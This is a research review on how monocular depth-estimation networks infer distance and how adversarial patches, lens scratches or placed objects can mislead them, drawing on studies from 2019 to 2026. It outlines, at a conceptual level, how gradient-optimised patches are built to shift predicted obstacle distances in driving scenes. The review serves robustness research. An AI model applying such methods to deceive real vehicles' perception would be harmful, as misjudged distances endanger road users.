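# Adversarial robustness of monocular depth estimation to content placed in the scene

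## How distance is estimated from one image, and how scene content can mislead it

Monocular depth estimation (MDE) uses a network to predict a depth map, an array with one distance per pixel, from a single camera image. Its main applications are autonomous driving, robotics and augmented reality, partly because one camera costs less and takes up less room than a stereo pair or a laser scanner. A printed pattern, an object or projected light placed in the camera's view can cause errors in the predictions, and since 2020 researchers have built such content to measure how large the errors become. Driving research usually focuses on the predicted distance to an obstacle ahead, such as a car, pedestrian or barrier.

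### What one image leaves open

A camera records the direction from which light arrives but not how far it has travelled. In the pinhole model, the standard simplification of a camera, a point at distance Z along the viewing axis and X metres to the side of it appears x = fX/Z pixels from the image centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. If X and Z both double, x stays the same. A car 12 m away and a one-tenth scale model 1.2 m away can therefore produce the same image. Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks*, call estimating depth from one image ill-posed because the image alone lacks the necessary physical information, and the network has to infer it from regularities in its training data.

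Those regularities are depth cues, image features from which distance can be inferred. Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, take eight cues from research on human vision: position in the image, occlusion, texture density, linear perspective, apparent size, shading, focus blur and the haze over very distant objects. They expected only position and apparent size to matter in driving images. The resolution was too low for texture and blur, the range was too short for haze, and they judged the rest less relevant to the distance of obstacles. One of the cues they set aside was linear perspective, the convergence of parallel lines, which road edges provide in most driving images.

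### How networks learn distance

Supervised training compares the network's output with distances from a laser scanner or depth camera and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Van Dijk and de Croon date the first convolutional network of this kind to 2014. A method introduced two years later needs no measured distances, only pairs of images from two cameras side by side. The network predicts each pixel's disparity, which is its horizontal shift between the two views. Training uses these shifts to rebuild one view from the other and penalises any mismatch with the real photograph. Disparity equals the camera spacing times the focal length, divided by distance, so the shifts can be converted to distances in metres when the spacing is known.

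Training from video works the same way, except that a neighbouring frame replaces the second camera's image and a second network estimates how the camera moved between the two frames. Because this motion is only estimated, the overall scale of the depths is undetermined unless something else fixes it.

Most of the models in this literature rely on the KITTI dataset. In *Vision meets Robotics*, Geiger, Lenz and colleagues describe recording six hours of traffic in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, from a station wagon with two stereo camera pairs and a rotating laser scanner. The raw recordings they released were all made in daytime, on five days in September and October 2011. All four cameras were 1.65 m above the road, with about 54 cm between the two cameras of a pair, and the team did not change this arrangement between days. A network trained only on KITTI is therefore trained on images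 with one camera height and very nearly one focal length, and it can learn both as constants.

Koledić, Petrović and colleagues (2024), in *GVDepth*, measured how much accuracy a network loses when the camera changes. A plain network trained on KITTI had a mean relative error of 6.0% on KITTI's test images and 46.3% on Argoverse, a driving dataset from a different camera. When they gave the network the camera's focal length, height and tilt and trained it to use them, the Argoverse error fell to 10.5%. These 2024 results come from networks trained on a single dataset, but they show how heavily a network's distance estimates can depend on one camera.

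The attack studies repeatedly involve two kinds of network, convolutional networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network computes each value from a small neighbourhood in the previous layer, so influence spreads across the image layer by layer, and nearby pixels affect a given prediction through more paths than distant ones. A vision transformer divides the image into tiles, and the representation of each tile can draw on all the others from the first layer onward. This difference matters when a pattern is some distance from the obstacle whose depth it is meant to change. MDE moved towards transformers in 2021, when a model called DPT replaced the convolutional core of its predecessor, MiDaS, with a transformer.

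MiDaS also made relative depth common. A relative prediction is correct only up to an unknown scale, and in some models an unknown offset, so it is not in metres. The pioneering models worked this way because, as *ZipDepth* (2026) recounts, they pooled depth labels from laser scanners, depth cameras, stereo matching and crowd-sourced annotation, which do not share a unit. The training loss therefore first fits the best scale and offset for each image and penalises only the remaining error. Depth Anything (2024) extended the approach to about 62 million unlabelled images. The survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) treats large-scale pretraining and synthetic data as the two critical ingredients of such foundation models, the general-purpose networks that now dominate the field.

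An attack's effect is harder to measure when a model outputs only relative depth. Because the offset is unknown, the output doesn't show whether one point is twice as far away as another, and *The Multipath Blind Spot* (2026) notes that recovering metres from such a model requires an external cue. Reporting an error in metres therefore requires fitting a scale and an offset first, and the reported error depends on which pixels are used for the fit.

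Metric models predict depth in metres. They must account for focal length, because a longer lens enlarges an object just as a shorter distance would. Metric3D predicts depth as if every image came from a camera with one standard focal length, then rescales the result to the real camera's focal length. UniDepth predicts the camera's parameters together with the depth. Neither approach has solved the problem, and *What the Averages Hide* (2026) reports that metric models still fail in everyday scenes, mostly by getting the scale wrong.

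### Three relations between the image and distance

The pinhole model yields three relations that matter on a road. Take an obstacle of true height H at distance Z. Its top and bottom are equally far away, so each lands in the image at f/Z times its real offset from the viewing axis, and the difference between them is h = fH/Z pixels. Rearranged, this gives distance from known size:

Z = fH/h

The second relation starts from the ground contact point, the place in the image where the obstacle meets the ground. Let the camera look level from a height Y above a flat road. Every point of the road lies Y metres below the viewing axis and so appears y = fY/Z pixels below the centre of the image. As Z grows without limit, y shrinks to zero, and the row it approaches is the horizon row. Measured from that row, the ground contact point gives

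Z = fY/y

van Dijk and de Croon state both relations, and *Road Curb Detection and Localization with Monocular Forward-view Vehicle Camera* (2020) derives the one for ground contact independently, to measure how far away a kerb is. The size relation requires the obstacle's true height, hence some recognition of what the obstacle is. Ground contact works for an object of any kind, but only on flat ground and with a camera whose height and tilt are known.

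The third relation concerns the road itself. Two edges W metres apart, at the same distance, appear

w = fW/Z

pixels apart. Dividing by y = fY/Z gives w/y = W/Y, in which neither the distance nor the focal length appears. A lane of constant width therefore narrows in proportion to its height below the horizon row and closes to a point on it. That convergence can reveal where the horizon row lies, and a network needs the horizon row before it can use ground contact at all.

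This worked example uses camera values from KITTI. The camera height is 1.65 m, and the focal length of the left colour camera is 721.5 pixels in the calibration for 26 September 2011, so the product fY is about 1,190. The lane in the table is 3.5 m wide, and the car is 1.5 m tall.

| Quantity | At 12 m | At 30 m |
|---|---|---|
| Ground contact point below the horizon row | 99 pixels | 40 pixels |
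| Width of the lane | 210 pixels | 84 pixels |
| Height of the car | 90 pixels | 36 pixels |
| Distance error from one pixel in y | 0.12 m | 0.76 m |
| Distance error from one pixel in w | 0.06 m | 0.36 m |

Differentiating Z = fY/y shows that a displacement of one pixel changes the distance by about Z²/(fY), so the error grows with the square of the distance. Many networks work on reduced images. At half size, the focal length in pixels also halves, and a one-pixel error in the ground contact point then changes the distance by 0.24 m at 12 m and 1.5 m at 30 m.

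A car's apparent size and its point of contact with the ground give almost equally precise distance estimates, because a car is nearly as tall as KITTI's cameras are high. Pixel precision is therefore a poor explanation if a network prefers ground contact. A better candidate is that estimating distance from size requires knowing the car's real height, H.

Camera tilt and road slope complicate the relation. Koledić and colleagues re-estimated KITTI's camera height at 1.659 m, close to the published figure, but they also found a tilt of 0.664 degrees. At KITTI's focal length, that tilt puts the horizon row about 8 pixels above the centre of projection. Measuring y from the centre instead would place an obstacle at 12 m about 13 m away, and one at 30 m about 38 m away. The tilt also varied between recordings, which they attribute to inconsistencies in KITTI's official calibration. Slopes have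 a similar effect, because distance from ground contact depends on the line towards which the ground recedes. *Temporally Consistent Horizon Lines* (2019) computes the true horizon in KITTI images from the direction of gravity and shows that it separates from this line on a rising or falling road.

The point where an object meets the ground may also be hidden. The network of Koledić and colleagues makes one distance estimate from size and another from vertical position, and gives an uncertainty for each. In one of their example images, the uncertainty of the position estimate rose sharply at a car whose contact with the ground was hidden.

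### Misleading content in the scene

An attack through scene content adds something to the scene in front of the camera, such as a printed pattern, a shaped or painted object, or light cast on a surface. The attacker does not touch the camera or its software, and every camera that passes records the addition.

One kind of attack adds faint noise to the whole image. In *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) changed KITTI images imperceptibly, aiming to make cars, pedestrians and riders appear 100 m away. Before the attack, the four convolutional networks they tested, all now outdated, placed these targets about 21 m away on average. The strongest attack raised that mean to between 57 and 80 m, depending on the network. The noise has to reach every pixel, including the sky, so the attacker must control the digital image.

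In the same experiments, noise computed separately for each image raised the typical error over the whole depth map from 4 or 5 m to as much as 42 m, while a single noise pattern used for all images raised it to at most 9.8 m. A pattern placed in the scene also has to work for many images, since it is seen from many viewpoints. This makes the attack harder, but the pattern, unlike the noise, does not have to be faint.

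The other kind of attack tampers with the lens. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied small scratches that turn a bright light, such as a headlamp, into a streak across the image. On nuScenes, another driving dataset, the streaks made MDE networks place vehicles up to 32% closer or 36% farther away. Unlike a pattern in the scene, which affects any vehicle that passes, a scratched lens affects only the vehicle carrying it. The three networks tested, MonoDepth2, md4all and DCPI-Depth, are not among the foundation models.

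The most common form of scene content in this research is the adversarial patch, a visible pattern confined to one area and optimised to make a network predict wrongly. The optimisation usually assumes white-box access, meaning full access to the target network, which lets an attacker compute the gradient. For each pixel of the patch, the gradient gives the direction of change that moves the predicted distance the desired way. Yamanaka and colleagues choose a target distance d and insert a patch P into a training image, for which the network F returns a depth map. They then repeatedly adjust the patch, leaving the network unchanged, to minimise the sum of |F − d| over the pixels that the patch covers.

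A patch made from one fixed image would probably fail in a street, where its size, angle and brightness change from frame to frame. Yamanaka and colleagues therefore randomly vary the patch's brightness, contrast, scale, rotation and perspective, and add noise, before each insertion. The optimisation then produces a pattern that works on average over those changes. This kind of training is standard for patches meant for the physical world, but it covers only the changes the designer simulated, so a physical test provides separate evidence.

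A pattern transfers if it also works against a network or obstacle it was not made for. Transfer matters because a real attacker may not know which network a vehicle uses. It was weak in the whole-image experiments of Zhang and colleagues, where the strongest noise, tested on networks it was not made for, changed the mean estimated distance of the targets from about 21 m to between 23 and 36 m. Results for faint noise may not apply to visible patches, but they are reason enough to treat white-box results, where the attacker knows the network, as an upper range.

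The geometric relations suggest that scene content could make an obstacle seem farther away by adding an edge that resembles its ground contact point but lies higher in the image. To add 20% to the distance, the apparent contact point would have to rise by about 17 pixels for an obstacle at 12 m, but by only about 7 pixels at 30 m. Van Dijk and de Croon found that MonoDepth, a network from 2017, relied on ground contact and ignored apparent size. However, an optimised patch does not have to use any such cue, because gradient-based optimisation can also exploit responses that have no geometric meaning. A successful patch is therefore weak evidence by itself about what the network has learned.

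It also matters which object's distance the attacker tries to change. The patches of Yamanaka and colleagues falsify the predicted depth of the surface they cover. A patch on the road in front of a car has to change the prediction for pixels it does not cover. The argument for such patches relies on the claim of road dependence, that the predicted distances of obstacles are especially sensitive to nearby road pixels.

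## Experiments that change depth cues one at a time

Changing one cue in an image while keeping the others fixed shows more directly than an attack which cues a network has learned, because any change in the predicted distance must come from the edit. Van Dijk and de Croon tested four networks this way in 2019, measuring the depth maps produced from edited images without examining the networks' internal workings.

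The four networks are all convolutional and are from 2017 and 2018, so these results are dated. MonoDepth learned from stereo pairs, SfMLearner and LKVOLearner from video, and Semodepth from both stereo pairs and measured distances.

### Apparent size against vertical position

The main experiment used objects, mostly cars, cut out of KITTI images. Van Dijk and de Croon labelled each object with its position and orientation relative to the camera, for example one lane to the left and facing the camera. They then marked empty places in the test images where an object with that label would look plausible. A car pasted at its original size and position had a relative distance of 1, and they simulated greater distances in steps of 0.1 up to 3.

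At a relative distance of 3, correct perspective shrinks the car to a third of its original size and moves its ground contact point up, to a third of its original distance below the horizon row. Van Dijk and de Croon made both changes in one set of images, which served as a control. They moved only the contact point in a second set and reduced only the car's size in a third. To get the predicted distance, they averaged the depth map over a flat area on the car's front or rear, so that the network's estimate of the car's length could not affect the result.

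When the car's vertical position and size both changed, three networks followed the correct distance closely, and LKVOLearner overestimated it. When only the vertical position changed, all four still roughly followed the intended distance, though Semodepth slightly underestimated it and the others slightly overestimated it. When only the size changed, the distance estimates of all four stayed the same, even for a car shrunk to a third of its size.

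On flat ground, the networks' distance estimates were geometrically reasonable. A car that shrinks while its contact point stays put looks exactly like a miniature car at the original distance, and a car that keeps its apparent size while its contact point rises looks like an oversized car farther away. However, the fact that real cars do not come in such sizes had no influence on the estimates. Human distance judgements do respond to size. Van Dijk and de Croon cite an experiment with cubes in which apparent size affected people's estimates even though they did not know the true size and could also use the cubes' vertical position.

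Size may still have played some part, because MonoDepth's estimates were more scattered when only the position changed than when both cues agreed.

The four networks were trained in different ways, and van Dijk and de Croon concluded that the preference for vertical position does not depend strongly on architecture or training method. However, they used only KITTI images, in which the camera height never changes. They suggest that the preference could come from the lack of variation in the training images, or from convolutional networks handling a shifted object more consistently than a rescaled one, but their experiments do not separate these causes. If the lack of variation is responsible, a network trained on images from many cameras might behave differently.

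### Camera tilt and roll

A network that uses ground contact could have learned a fixed horizon row from its training images, or it could find the row in each image. To tell which, Van Dijk and de Croon worked out the horizon row implied by the depth map. They fitted a straight line to the road surface's disparity against image row and extended it to zero disparity, which corresponds to infinite distance. The implied row would move one pixel for each pixel the true horizon moved if the network found the horizon in every image, and would stay still if the network had memorised the row.

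MonoDepth fell between the two. In unmodified KITTI images, the implied horizon moved 0.60 pixels for each pixel of true movement. But the correlation was only 0.50, and the true horizon varied by only about 10 pixels either way, so errors in the laser measurements could have distorted the figure.

A second test avoided the laser data by cropping each image at seven heights, which moved the horizon by a known amount, up to 30 pixels up or down. This imitates a camera tilt of two to three degrees. In the preprint, which covers only MonoDepth, van Dijk and de Croon report a coefficient of 0.71 and a much stronger correlation of 0.92. The other three networks also corrected for only part of the shift.

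An error in the estimated horizon can also affect the estimated distance to obstacles. Suppose a car brakes and its nose dips by 0.8 degrees, which raises everything in a full-size KITTI image by about 10 pixels. If the network corrects for 71% of this, about 3 pixels remain. By the ground contact relation, an obstacle at 30 m would then appear to be at about 32 m, and one at 12 m at about 12.4 m. These figures only illustrate the effect of a 71% correction, but van Dijk and de Croon confirmed that the disparities of obstacles changed with the height of the crop. They took this as a sign that the networks use an object's row in the image rather than its distance below the horizon, since cropping leaves that distance unchanged. Given the partial correction for the road surface, the networks seem more likely to use both.

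Camera roll, a rotation around the viewing axis, gave a similar result. Van Dijk and de Croon cut tilted crops at angles of up to 10 degrees in each direction and measured the slope of the road surface in the depth maps. All four networks detected the roll but underestimated it.

*GenDepth* (2023) describes this weakness as overfitting to vertical image position. It tests a network trained with one set of camera parameters while changing the tilt, height and focal length one at a time. One test lowers the camera from 1.5 m to 1.2 m. A network that had memorised the old height and relied entirely on ground contact would place every obstacle 25% too far away. To address the overfitting, *GenDepth* keeps vertical position as a cue but gives the network information about the ground plane for the camera in use.

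### Edges and shadows

Van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road to test whether ground contact works as a depth cue for objects absent from the training data. MonoDepth's depth map showed flat road where they stood. Using only MonoDepth, they then looked for the features that cars have and these objects lacked. Their findings on colour, texture, edges and shadows come from one network and one dataset.

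Colour mattered little. The table gives MonoDepth's absolute relative error (the average error as a fraction of the true distance) on several versions of the KITTI images.

| Version of the images | Absolute relative error |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.124 |
| False colours, original brightness | 0.128 |
| Greyscale | 0.130 |
| One unrealistic flat colour per object class | 0.192 |
| One flat colour per object class, averaged from the real images | 0.244 |

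The error rose sharply only when the original pattern of light and dark was gone. The unrealistic flat colours raised the error less than the realistic ones did, possibly because they differ more from one another and keep neighbouring objects distinct. Flat colours probably also erase the shadow under each car, since the shadow falls on the road and takes the road's colour. The rise in error is therefore weak evidence that surface texture itself matters.

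MonoDepth still detected a car after van Dijk and de Croon removed its interior and left only the outline. The bottom and side edges alone produced almost the same shape in the depth map as the whole car, but without the bottom edge, the two sides appeared as separate thin objects. MonoDepth also detected pasted triangles as obstacles, whether they had a car's texture or were plain black, and seemed to estimate their distances from their lowest points.

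The published version adds an experiment in which Van Dijk and de Croon varied the brightness and thickness of the object's bottom edge on 60 backgrounds and compared the predicted distance with the prediction for a realistic object. With a black edge at least 13 pixels thick, the average difference was below 10%. A white edge with similar contrast to the road did not achieve this, so contrast alone cannot explain the effect. Nearly every car in KITTI has a dark shadow beneath it, and MonoDepth seems to have learned to treat that shadow as a sign of an obstacle.

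Results for the fridge and the dog supported this explanation. MonoDepth detected both when a black shadow was added beneath them, although it detected the fridge only up to the gap between its doors.

Hu, Zhang and Okatani, in *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2019), trained a second network to pick out the pixels relevant to a depth estimate. They too found that depth networks often use only some of the edges in an image.

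### How far the results from edited images extend

Pasted objects can look unnatural, and a network may respond to the pasting itself. The control images partly address this. Most of the networks estimated distance correctly for pasted cars when size and position agreed, so pasting alone did not cause the failure to respond to size. The fridge and the dog also served as their own controls, since adding a shadow to the same cut-out changed the result.

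However, driving images hardly ever contain a car at a third of its normal size, and a network's response to such a conflict between cues may not reveal how much it relies on size when the cues agree. The experiments show how a particular edit affects the network's depth estimates, but they do not fully explain how the network estimates depth.

The experiments also provide little evidence about patterns found by optimisation, which need not resemble the few edits that van Dijk and de Croon tried. For instance, the finding that MonoDepth barely responds to colour does not mean that every coloured pattern is harmless. Positive findings are more useful. A dark edge strongly affects where MonoDepth places the bottom of an obstacle, and an attack could plausibly exploit that response.

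### Texture against shape in later networks

*Deep Digging into the Generalization of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2022) compared three convolutional networks (Monodepth2, PackNet-SfM and R-MSFM6), a transformer and a hybrid of the two types on three altered versions of each of the 697 KITTI test images. A watercolour effect smoothed the texture, a pencil-sketch effect removed it, and style transfer replaced it with the texture of another picture.

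The convolutional networks and the transformer all gave plausible depth maps for the watercolours. With style transfer, the convolutional networks' depth maps became unrecognisable, while the transformer's were generally reliable but missed details such as pedestrians. The paper concludes that convolutional networks are strongly biased towards texture and transformers towards shape.

This suggests that the types differ, but the transformer and the hybrid were the paper's own models and differed from the convolutional networks in more than architecture. Style transfer also disturbs edges and brightness, the features that mattered most in MonoDepth. Bae, Hwang and Im, in *A Study on the Generality of Neural Network Structures for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023), applied the same three alterations to a wider range of networks. Both studies concern the accuracy of whole depth maps, so neither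 isolates the distance to an obstacle or the role of its ground contact point.

### Current models in rendered scenes

Computer-generated scenes avoid cut-and-paste edges because the renderer redraws the shadows, reflections and perspective after each change. Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025) used such scenes in *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* to test nine models: MiDaS, Depth Anything, Depth Anything V2, ZoeDepth, UniDepthV2, Metric3D V2, Marigold, Depth Pro and MoGe. These models are much closer to current practice than the 2017 and 2018 networks.

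The benchmark has 38 scenes, each built around a chair, desk, cabinet, fish or cactus. Nugent and colleagues made 12 types of change to them, producing 13,693 variations. The table shows the results for 11 of the types, averaged over the nine models. The first column of figures is the mean relative error on the main object, and the second is how much that error varied between versions of the same scene. Lower is better in both columns.

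| Change | Average error | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| Camera roll | 2.06 | 0.42 |
| Bars placed in front of the object | 1.97 | 0.35 |
| Dolly zoom | 1.94 | 0.55 |
| New material on the object | 1.77 | 0.31 |
| Object moved | 1.75 | 0.26 |
| Object rotated | 1.74 | 0.31 |
| Camera pan or tilt | 1.72 | 0.35 |
| New lighting | 1.72 | 0.18 |
| Object resized | 1.72 | 0.18 |
| New materials throughout the scene | 1.71 | 0.37 |
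| Object bent or reshaped | 1.68 | 0.40 |

In a dolly zoom, the camera changes its focal length while moving forwards or backwards, so that the object stays about the same size in the image. Dolly zoom and camera roll were among the hardest changes for the models, although neither alters the object itself. Depth Pro had the lowest average error, at 1.24, but its error under camera roll was less stable than UniDepthV2's. In one rolled image of a fish, Depth Pro predicted that the middle of the body was closest to the camera, when it was actually the head.

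When Nugent and colleagues enlarged the object and moved the camera so that the object covered exactly the same pixels as before, the models' errors hardly varied. These errors reflect only the object's predicted shape, because Nugent and colleagues first adjusted the prediction to fit the true depths of that object's own pixels, which removes any error in its overall distance. The test therefore shows that the predicted shape was stable, but it cannot show whether the models placed the object at the right distance, so it does not answer van Dijk and de Croon's main question.

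The same limit applies to the other rows. The models coped well with new lighting, including strong shadows, but the shadow under a car may still matter, because the scenes contain no roads or traffic and a model could recover a chair's shape accurately while misjudging its distance. The problems with camera roll suggest that a change of viewpoint can still cause errors in newer models, though the error here is in an object's shape, while van Dijk and de Croon measured the angle of a road.

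The models' errors varied more when an object's material changed than when the lighting did, even though a chair covered in floor tiles has the same shape as a wooden one. Depth Anything V2 was among the steadiest models under material changes, which Nugent and colleagues tentatively attribute to its large training set of real images. It did less well when bars hid part of an object. In one example, it predicted that the seat of a chair was nearly vertical.

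### Cue information inside large vision models

Another method is to examine a model's internal features, the values it computes on the way to its output. Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024) did this in *DepthCues* for 20 large vision models, including the depth models MiDaS and Depth Anything V2. They kept each model fixed and trained a small network, called a probe, to solve a task from the model's features. If the probe succeeds, the features contain the information the task requires.

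There were six tasks, one for each cue:

- **Elevation:** find the horizon line.
- **Perspective:** find the point where parallel lines meet.
- **Size:** decide which of two objects is larger in reality.
- **Occlusion:** decide whether something partly hides an object.
- **Light and shadow:** match a shadow to its object.
- **Texture gradient:** decide which of two regions of a textured surface is nearer.

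Depth Anything V2 had the best average score, though no model did well on every task. MiDaS, also trained for depth, scored below several models trained without depth labels. Models trained on single images were relatively weak on texture gradients. Across the 20 models, those that scored better on the cue tasks also tended to estimate depth more accurately.

This correlation does not show that a model uses the cues to estimate depth. The tasks also do not directly test estimates of obstacle distance. Finding the horizon is only the first step in using ground contact, and recognising that a lorry is larger than a car is only the first step in using apparent size. A model might encode both kinds of information and still estimate distance from vertical position alone, as MonoDepth did.

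Danier and colleagues also ran a more causal test. They trained the image model DINOv2 on the six tasks and then measured its depth accuracy on indoor images. The newly trained features alone gave 87.1%, slightly below the original features' 87.8%. Combining the two sets gave 88.5%, while adding random noise instead gave no improvement. Training on the cues therefore appears to add some useful information, but the gain is small.

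Depth Anything V2 builds on DINOv2. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) looks for depth cues in DINOv2 by editing images to remove some cues and preserve others. It identifies three main groups of features, of which one responds to converging lines, one to soft shadows and one to abrupt changes in fine detail. The first group corresponds to linear perspective, a cue that van Dijk and de Croon had set aside. DINOv2 is a general image model, however, so a depth estimator built on it might not use all of these features.

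### Errors compared with human judgements

People also misjudge distance in photographs, and their errors are systematic enough to compare with those of networks. Kubota and Fukiage (2025), in *Human-like monocular depth biases in deep neural networks*, collected distance judgements from 742 people for points in 654 indoor photographs. People tended to see lower points as nearer, and their judgements of points at the same true distance differed by about four metres between the bottom and the top of the image.

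The study compared these errors with those of 64 depth models and found that the models shared some of them, but far fewer than people shared with one another. After the part explained by the true distances was removed, the correlation was about 0.81 between two groups of people. Between people and models it was mostly 0.15 to 0.2, with a maximum of around 0.4.

Kubota and Fukiage (2025), in *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness*, extended the comparison to 652 KITTI images and 69 models. The most accurate models were not the most human-like, and they resembled one another more than they resembled people. This is in tension with the earlier study, which reported that more accurate models were more similar to humans in several respects. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the later study measured similarity image by image and also covered driving scenes. It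 also found that the models reproduced some other human errors more consistently than the tendency to see lower areas as nearer.

That last finding is compatible with van Dijk and de Croon's. With KITTI's fixed camera and mostly flat roads, a network can rely heavily on vertical position and still be accurate. Heavy reliance on a cue causes errors only when the cue is misleading. Kubota and Fukiage note that a model may make human-like errors while using different cues, and they recommend controlled changes to the cues as a next step.

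### Tests in which the cues mislead

*3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025) tests current depth models on illusions, such as flat surfaces that appear to have depth, and reports that the illusions consistently mislead them. This is evidence that newer models are still vulnerable to false depth cues in a scene. However, an illusion usually combines several cues, so it cannot show which of them misled the model.

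*Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) is the closest recent parallel to the pasted-car experiments. It tests models that answer questions about images in words, and compares apparent size with vertical position as depth cues, using pairs of objects in rendered scenes and photographs. In some pairs, both cues agree with the true depth order, and in others one cue suggests the wrong order. A further set balances the cues so that the nearer object is equally likely to be larger or smaller, and higher or lower, which means a model gains no advantage by picking the larger or lower object. The same design would suit depth estimators. Nugent and colleagues, Danier and colleagues, and Kubota and Fukiage tested newer depth models, but none put apparent size in conflict with the ground contact point in this way.

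Linear perspective is harder to isolate. *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs via Depth Ordering* (2026) controls it by changing the ground texture, and finds that adding perspective helps vision-language models put objects in the right depth order for most combinations of cues. It analyses perspective together with height in the image, because both arise from raising the camera above the ground. Road images pose the same problem, because changing the camera's height or tilt alters both the lane edges and the points where objects touch the ground. An experiment would have to edit the road markings separately to measure how much a depth estimator relies on them.

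## Gradient maps of the pixels that depth predictions respond to

Experiments with edited images can only test cues that a researcher has thought of in advance. A saliency map avoids this limitation by showing how strongly a chosen prediction responds to a small change in each pixel of an unaltered image. Saliency maps from 2024 are part of the evidence for the claim that depth models depend on the road.

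### Computing a saliency map for depth

Researchers first used saliency maps on image classifiers, which give one score per category, so there is a single number to differentiate. A depth network gives a number for every pixel. In 2019, *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation* argued that this rules out gradient-based methods. Later studies got around the problem by reducing part of the depth map to one number. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Road Markings*, do this in four steps:

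1. Choose an output region, such as the pixels of a car.
2. Average the predicted depth over that region to get a single number, m.
3. Differentiate m with respect to the red, green and blue values of every pixel in the image.
4. At each pixel, add the absolute values of the three derivatives and divide by 3.

The saliency S of a pixel is therefore

S = (|∂m/∂R| + |∂m/∂G| + |∂m/∂B|) / 3

One backward pass through the network gives all the derivatives, as it does in a white-box attack.

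If the three derivatives at a pixel are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, S is 0.2. Taking absolute values stops the colours from cancelling one another, but it discards the direction of the effect, so we cannot tell from a high S whether brightening the pixel would make the car seem nearer or farther away. Effects can still cancel in the averaging step. If brightening a road pixel raised the predicted depth of a car's roof and lowered that of its bumper by the same amount, m would not change and S would be zero.

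Liu and colleagues rescale each map to run from 0 to 1. This makes the patterns comparable between networks whose outputs have different units, but it hides how strongly each network responds. Even a network that barely responds to any pixel has a map with a maximum of 1.

### The finding of road dependence

Liu and colleagues studied three convolutional networks (Monodepth2, Depth Hints and ManyDepth) and five that they class as transformers (MiDaS, AdaBins, GLPN, DPT and Depth Anything). All eight were trained on KITTI or a mixture of datasets. The scenes were 100 randomly selected KITTI images, and the obstacles were pictures of cars, pedestrians and roadblocks from the internet.

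The paper reports that all eight networks depend on the road when predicting the depth of different objects. The road close to the chosen region consistently showed high saliency, even when the region and the road were some distance apart. The cases with a gap between them are the most informative, since it is unsurprising that a prediction responds to pixels inside or right beside the object.

However, the paper shows example maps for only three of the networks, Monodepth2, GLPN and DPT, and it gives no aggregate measure of saliency, such as the share of total saliency that fell on the road across the 100 scenes. The claim about all eight networks therefore depends on the researchers' visual reading of the maps.

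An aggregate measure would have to account for area, because the road fills much of a typical driving image and would receive a large share of the saliency even if the network responded equally to every pixel. It would also have to account for distance within the image. The pixels just below a car are usually road, but they are also among the closest to the car, which gives them extra influence in a convolutional network. Comparing them with pixels equally far above and to the side of the car would help to show whether their influence comes from being road or from being close.

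The way the maps are displayed could also affect how people interpret them by eye. Liu and colleagues multiply each map by 2.5 and add it to the photograph, so that salient pixels turn white. If the photograph also runs from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel with a value of 0.5 turns white at a saliency of 0.2, while a dark pixel with a value of 0.1 turns white only at 0.36. Pale asphalt and lane markings would therefore look more salient than dark cars or foliage with the same saliency.

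Liu and colleagues explain the pattern by perspective. They say the lane shows how the scene recedes towards the vanishing point, and its constant width provides a scale for judging the real size of objects on or near it. The maps do not test this explanation. The claim about scale is also hard to reconcile with van Dijk and de Croon's finding that four older networks did not use a car's apparent size, although none of those networks is among the eight.

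These results date from 2024, and the newest of the eight networks is the first version of Depth Anything. They do not cover Depth Anything V2, Depth Pro or any version of UniDepth. Liu and colleagues then used the maps to design a road patch and compared it with patches in other places, which is a more direct test than the maps.

### Which predictions a patch location can affect

Yamanaka and colleagues had reversed the calculation in 2020. They fixed a region R of the input, where a patch might go, and mapped the predictions that this region could affect. For the predicted depth D(p) at output pixel p, their measure is

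H(p) = |Σ ∂D(p)/∂I(q)|

where the sum covers every colour value q inside R. The calculation uses only the patch's location and not its pattern, so it describes the sensitivity of the network before any attack.

The method was applied to one convolutional network from 2018. The outputs with high H closely matched the area where the depth map changed after two patches were inserted, one designed to look near and the other far away. The errors stayed in and around the patches. This suggests that the gradient had some predictive value, but the patches were optimised to change the predicted depth of the surface they covered, so a local effect was likely anyway. The example did not test whether a patch on the road could change the predicted depth of a separate obstacle.

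H can also underestimate how much an optimised patch could change the predicted depth, because such a patch can brighten some pixels and darken others. H adds the derivatives before taking the absolute value, so it measures the response to brightening the whole region evenly. If a region has only two pixels, with derivatives of 0.3 and −0.3, H is zero, yet brightening the first pixel by 0.1 and darkening the second by 0.1 would change the predicted depth by about 0.06.

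Yamanaka and colleagues also mapped activity inside the network by adapting Grad-CAM, a method for classifiers that uses a network's internal features as well as its gradients. At each location in a layer, they multiplied each feature's value by the derivative of the predicted depth with respect to that feature, then added up the absolute values of the products. They summed the results over the encoder's layers and over the output pixels in the patch region.

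Without a patch, the gradient map covered a wide area around the region. With either patch in place, it shrank to the patch. Yamanaka and colleagues interpret this as the patch drawing the network's attention, so that the surroundings contribute less to the estimate. That is plausible, but an unoptimised high-contrast pattern might have a similar effect, because strong contrast can produce large feature values. They show maps only for no patch, the near patch and the far patch, and include no ordinary pattern of similar contrast for comparison.

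Whatever the cause, the change in the maps matters for choosing patch locations, because the network may respond quite differently once a patch is present than it did to the clean image from which a saliency map was made.

### The perspective claim behind π-Jack

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *π-Jack*, used saliency maps to motivate an attack that places ordinary objects in a scene. Drawing on optical illusions in which surrounding lines alter how people see length or slope, they hypothesized that depth networks might rely on perspective cues and be open to similar deception. They describe their maps as a preliminary validation of this idea.

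The maps come from Monodepth2 and cover two driving scenes. The predicted depth of a road sign responded most to the pavement and the distant trees along the horizon. The predicted depth of a car responded most to the road and a roadside building. Zheng and colleagues argue that the lines of the road and the building's window frames form a spatial grid, and that the faint, blurred trees provide a reference for what is far away.

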